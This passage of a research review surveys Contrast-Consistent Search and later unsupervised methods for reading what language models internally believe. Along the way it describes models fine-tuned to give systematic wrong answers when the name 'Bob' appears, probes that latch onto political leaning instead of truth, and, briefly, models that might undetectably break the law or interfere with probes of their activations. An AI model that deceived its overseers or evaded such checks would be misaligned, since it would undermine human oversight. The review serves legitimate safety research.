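Burns answered that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared about whether the 20 probes sort statements differently. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will fit between them, and all will classify statements in nearly the same way. In an example from the discussion of Roger's post, every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1), so each number on its own is a perfect classifier. The corresponding directions are at right angles to each other but carry the same information.

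Roger's own figures partly support Burns here. On UnifiedQA the first probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%, so they must agree on at least 83% of the questions. Counting directions at right angles is therefore a poor way to count beliefs. But the experiment can't confirm Burns's hypothesis, which depends on whether probes diverge on questions where human opinion differs from the truth, because these datasets contain few such questions.

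Roger also removed the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Burns took this as a hint that there is only one truth-like feature. Another participant in the discussion got the same result with artificial data unrelated to language models, so the drop is weak evidence about how many such features a model has.

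### Repairing the normalisation

Critics also questioned the normalisation step, which is supposed to hide the appended answer. R. Huben pointed out in an early critique of the paper that subtracting an average can shrink a difference without erasing it. For example, a number might be +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", but reversed in a random 1% of texts. The averages are then 0.98 and −0.98, so after normalisation a typical "Yes" text has 0.02 and a typical "No" text has −0.02. The sign still reveals the word 99% of the time. A probe with a large enough weight on this number would have a low loss and answer "Yes" to almost everything.

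Burns replied that the method didn't seem to find such features in practice, which satisfied Huben. The accuracy figures support this, since a probe that always answers "Yes" scores about 50% on balanced data, well below the average for CCS.

Normalisation can also weaken the signal for truth. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that CCS can fail when one answer is correct much more often than the other in the training data. Normalisation may be the cause. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, most of the "Yes" texts are true, and their average contains much of the signal for truth. For a number that is +1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, subtracting the average reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36, so another feature can more easily become more prominent than truth.

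Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to deal with distracting features. They average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs whose averages are similar, and then normalise each group separately. Every pair contains one true and one false text, so truth should cancel out in the average and not affect the grouping. A feature common to both texts, such as "Banana", doesn't cancel. If "Banana" and "Shed" pairs fall into separate groups, the number in the earlier example is +1 for every "positive" text in the "Banana" group. Subtracting the group average reduces it to zero, so the probe can no longer use it.

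The table gives the accuracy in per cent on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words, standard | Random words, by cluster | Alice's opinion, standard | Alice's opinion, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 77 | 56 | 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 68 | 69 |
| Supervised probe (upper bound) | 94 | – | 85 | – |

Cluster normalisation improved CCS a lot, but CCS still did clearly worse than the supervised probe. The top principal component hardly benefited when the distraction was Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording. It probably wouldn't help with COPA either, because there the competing feature differs between the two halves of a pair, just as truth does.

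### Beliefs that belong to someone else

Laurito and colleagues say their repair doesn't separate what a model knows from what a simulated character would believe. Better normalisation can't solve this, and neither can further logical constraints. A person with mistaken but coherent opinions also rejects the negation of whatever they believe, so a model's representation of that person's opinions will pass the same consistency tests as a representation of the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Farquhar and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth.

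Burns knew this and relied on such features being few enough for researchers to list them and choose. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that it would help a model predict internet text to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Huben had made a similar objection, based on how well language models play roles. Neither side has counted the features, so they still disagree about what would help a model predict text.

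The experiments with Alice don't settle the question, because Burns had allowed that a model might represent a particular person's beliefs when the prompt calls for it, and these prompts were all about Alice. But that exception covers a lot of ordinary use, because people often state their own opinion when they ask a question, or paste in a document that argues for one side. Varma suggested looking beyond consistency to how a model computes its features, in case it represents truth in a structurally different way from other properties that pass the same tests.

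## Does the method work when answers are false or cannot be checked?

A probe that does well on the ten datasets could still fail in the cases Burns and colleagues had in mind, where a model's output is false or nobody can grade it. The model's activations may be different when it writes something false, and questions that people can't answer may differ from benchmark questions in ways that affect the probe.

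### A prefix of wrong answers

The original paper includes one test with misleading prompts. Before each prompt, Burns and colleagues put a list of questions with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models tend to continue a text the way it began, so Burns and colleagues expected wrong answers to the real question too, even where the activations still contained the right one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added the prefix.

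| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-J | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| T5 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | −9.5 | +1.7 |
| T0 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

The test had the hoped-for result on UnifiedQA. The misleading prefix lowered its zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But the prefix hardly misled the other five models, and on DeBERTa and T0, CCS lost slightly more accuracy than zero-shot did. Huben argued that either CCS avoids a rare failure, or nobody knows whether it is robust, because the prefix didn't mislead most of the models.

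It is also unclear how the prefix affected UnifiedQA. The authors note that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may simply have distracted the model. They also looked at which words UnifiedQA rated most likely after a film review. The top words were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but with it most of the likely words had nothing to do with sentiment, and many were numbers, like some of the answers in the prefix. The authors take this as some evidence that the model was imitating the false answers. It fits distraction at least as well, because a number is an irrelevant answer to a question about sentiment rather than a false one.

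The accuracy of CCS depended heavily on which activations it used. The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix cut its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for zero-shot. Even without a prefix, CCS did better on the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA than on the last ones. Burns and colleagues conclude that activations further from the output depend less on what the model is about to write. That is plausible, but it means a researcher who probes the wrong layer may just recover the model's false answer.

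Huben had a more basic complaint, that the paper scores CCS against the correct answers rather than against what the model knows. To separate the two, researchers need a model that gives a wrong answer even though they know it has the right one.

### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by fine-tuning eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model was trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high, or to judge a product review positive if it contained any word from a list of positive words.

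The main test combines the two difficulties that motivated CCS. The team trained probes only on the easiest quarter of questions, using Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only a model's easy answers, and its hard answers are wrong.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the hard questions, a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The team then calculated how much of that gap each method recovered:

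gap recovered = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The best supervised probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered, averaged over models and datasets.

| Method | Alice to Bob, any difficulty | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All data to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | – |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
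| Top principal component | 66 | 54 | 36 |

These results support part of the original hope. The models' activations contained the right answer even when the prompt led them to give Bob's wrong one, and probes could find it without any training on Bob's prompts. This worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes switched to predicting the model's output, consistent with what Burns and colleagues saw in UnifiedQA's decoder. CCS rarely switched, and its score on Alice's easy questions was a good guide to its score on Bob's hard ones, which is useful for someone who can check only the easy questions.

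The results in the last column are much worse. Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on the questions that researchers want answered, as Burns had suggested, and the share it recovered fell from 54% to 15%. They conclude that CCS gets no direct benefit from being unsupervised. They don't establish why the share fell, but mixing Alice's prompts with Bob's may well make some difference between the characters more prominent than truth.

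CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question followed one template, but −1%, slightly worse than the floor, when the team mixed many templates. The supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%. CCS rose back to 52% when every prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness.

The design also makes the task easier than the real one, because the models learned from correct answers in Alice's prompts, which developers can't supply for questions that nobody can answer. Mallen and colleagues also mention a harder case, in which a model always relies on something that differs from the truth only where people can't check. Such a model would have no trustworthy "Alice" to learn from.

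### Easy labels or coherent labels

The supervised result in the middle column is an example of easy-to-hard training. Researchers label questions that people can answer, train a model or probe on them, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder questions. This approach needs labels, which CCS was designed to avoid, but in this experiment it recovered considerably more than CCS did.

Burns's objection to labels still applies, however, because a probe trained on labels for easy questions could learn to track either the truth or human opinion. Experiments with the quirky models tested a related ambiguity, between the truth and the model's own output, and the middle-layer probes mostly tracked the truth. The experiments didn't test whether a probe would do so where the truth differs from human opinion.

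Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, kept the aim of using no labels but gave up probing. Burns is one of the co-authors. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model. It scores a set of labels as follows:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

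The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much weight this gets relative to contradictions. Suppose one statement is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Labelling both true fits a single idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other easier to predict. The contradiction count rules out labelling both a statement and its reverse true.

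Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

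The table shows the percentage accuracy of ICM, CCS and fine-tuning on existing labels. The labels are correct answers for GSM8K (school maths problems) and TruthfulQA, and crowdsourced human judgements for Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless reply.

| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
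| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM is clearly more accurate than CCS, even though Wen and colleagues used CCS's best layer and the better of its two labellings. But they compared a small probe on a fixed model with fine-tuning, without including a supervised probe, so their results can't show how much of the gap is due to the unsupervised objective.

One of their experiments comes closer to a task that people can't do well, judging which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM was right about 80% of the time, the same as a model trained on the correct labels. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

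ICM also relies on the model's own predictions, which Burns had wanted to avoid. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a reason why ICM can work anyway. It treats coherence as regularisation, a preference for simple solutions, with the pretrained model defining what counts as simple. On this account, the most coherent labels are the ones the model can describe most briefly. They will be correct when truth is the simplest pattern that fits the examples, which isn't guaranteed when a common misconception fits them too.

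Wen and colleagues propose mutual predictability as a solution to the problem that prominent features other than truth can satisfy logical constraints. But in one of their tasks, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing because that rule was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem. A method of this kind can recover only concepts that are already prominent in the model, and it may still recover a coherent concept other than truth.

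### Harder tests on newer models

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility for CCS and several rival methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team came from the research programme MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme, and worked with Fabien Roger. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM, a related method that needs more compute. Bootstrapped prompting repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled comparisons, such as which of two numbers is larger.

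The first tests added distracting features. The models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, but the prompt first attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Odd punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which suggests that more prominent distractions do more damage. Cluster normalisation, which had helped CCS ignore Alice's opinion in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, made no appreciable difference here.

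In a set of political statements, political leaning was a distraction already present in the data. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exception was an ensemble, which combined the scores of many principal components instead of using only the top one. But ensembles didn't reliably help. When the prompt asked about sexual content in online comments, ensembles mostly picked up toxicity, as the other methods did.

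The team then varied how many of the training examples were correct. CCS did much worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct than when the set was balanced, as earlier work on label imbalance would suggest. But when all the solutions were incorrect, it did as well as with the balanced set or better. This is puzzling, because normalisation should remove the signal for truth equally in both cases.

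Imbalance matters most when people want to detect something rare. The researchers used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some harmful, and trained on sets in which 99% or 100% were safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on the unbalanced data, scored above 0.75 AUROC. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one. Unsupervised methods had done poorly on this task even with balanced data. In a blog post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team attributes this partly to features such as answer length.

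The remaining test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variation that comes from within the maths scores. With G for the maths scores and P for the political ones,

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

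If both sets of scores have the same mean and a variance of 4, the result is 2/4, or 50%, so the method is equally confident about both. If every opinion gets the same middling score, the result is 100%. If each set has a variance of only 1 but their means are 4 apart, the result is 0.5/5, or 10%, because the method mainly separates maths from politics.

No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS largely separated the two subjects. According to the blog post, bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent, which illustrates why coherence can't guarantee truth. The researchers admit that this mixture of questions is artificial and made the subjects unusually easy to separate.

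No technique did reliably well on all three challenges, though ensembles sometimes helped, as did training a probe on both the CCS loss and easy labels.

### Failures that give no warning

The researchers found all these failures because they had the answers. A user with questions that nobody can answer would see confident predictions and perhaps a low loss, but a probe that has found political leaning could produce both. A standard benchmark without the distraction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the probe could still score well on it.

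Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could collect labelled cases to check the detector, so its mistakes might stay hidden until one did serious harm. The researchers' own tests were easier, because they used correct answers to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" and chose the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary maths problems.

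They recommend that developers test new methods on labelled datasets that reproduce the expected difficulties, but real tasks may contain difficulties nobody thought to include. Their tests also don't cover models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read their activations.
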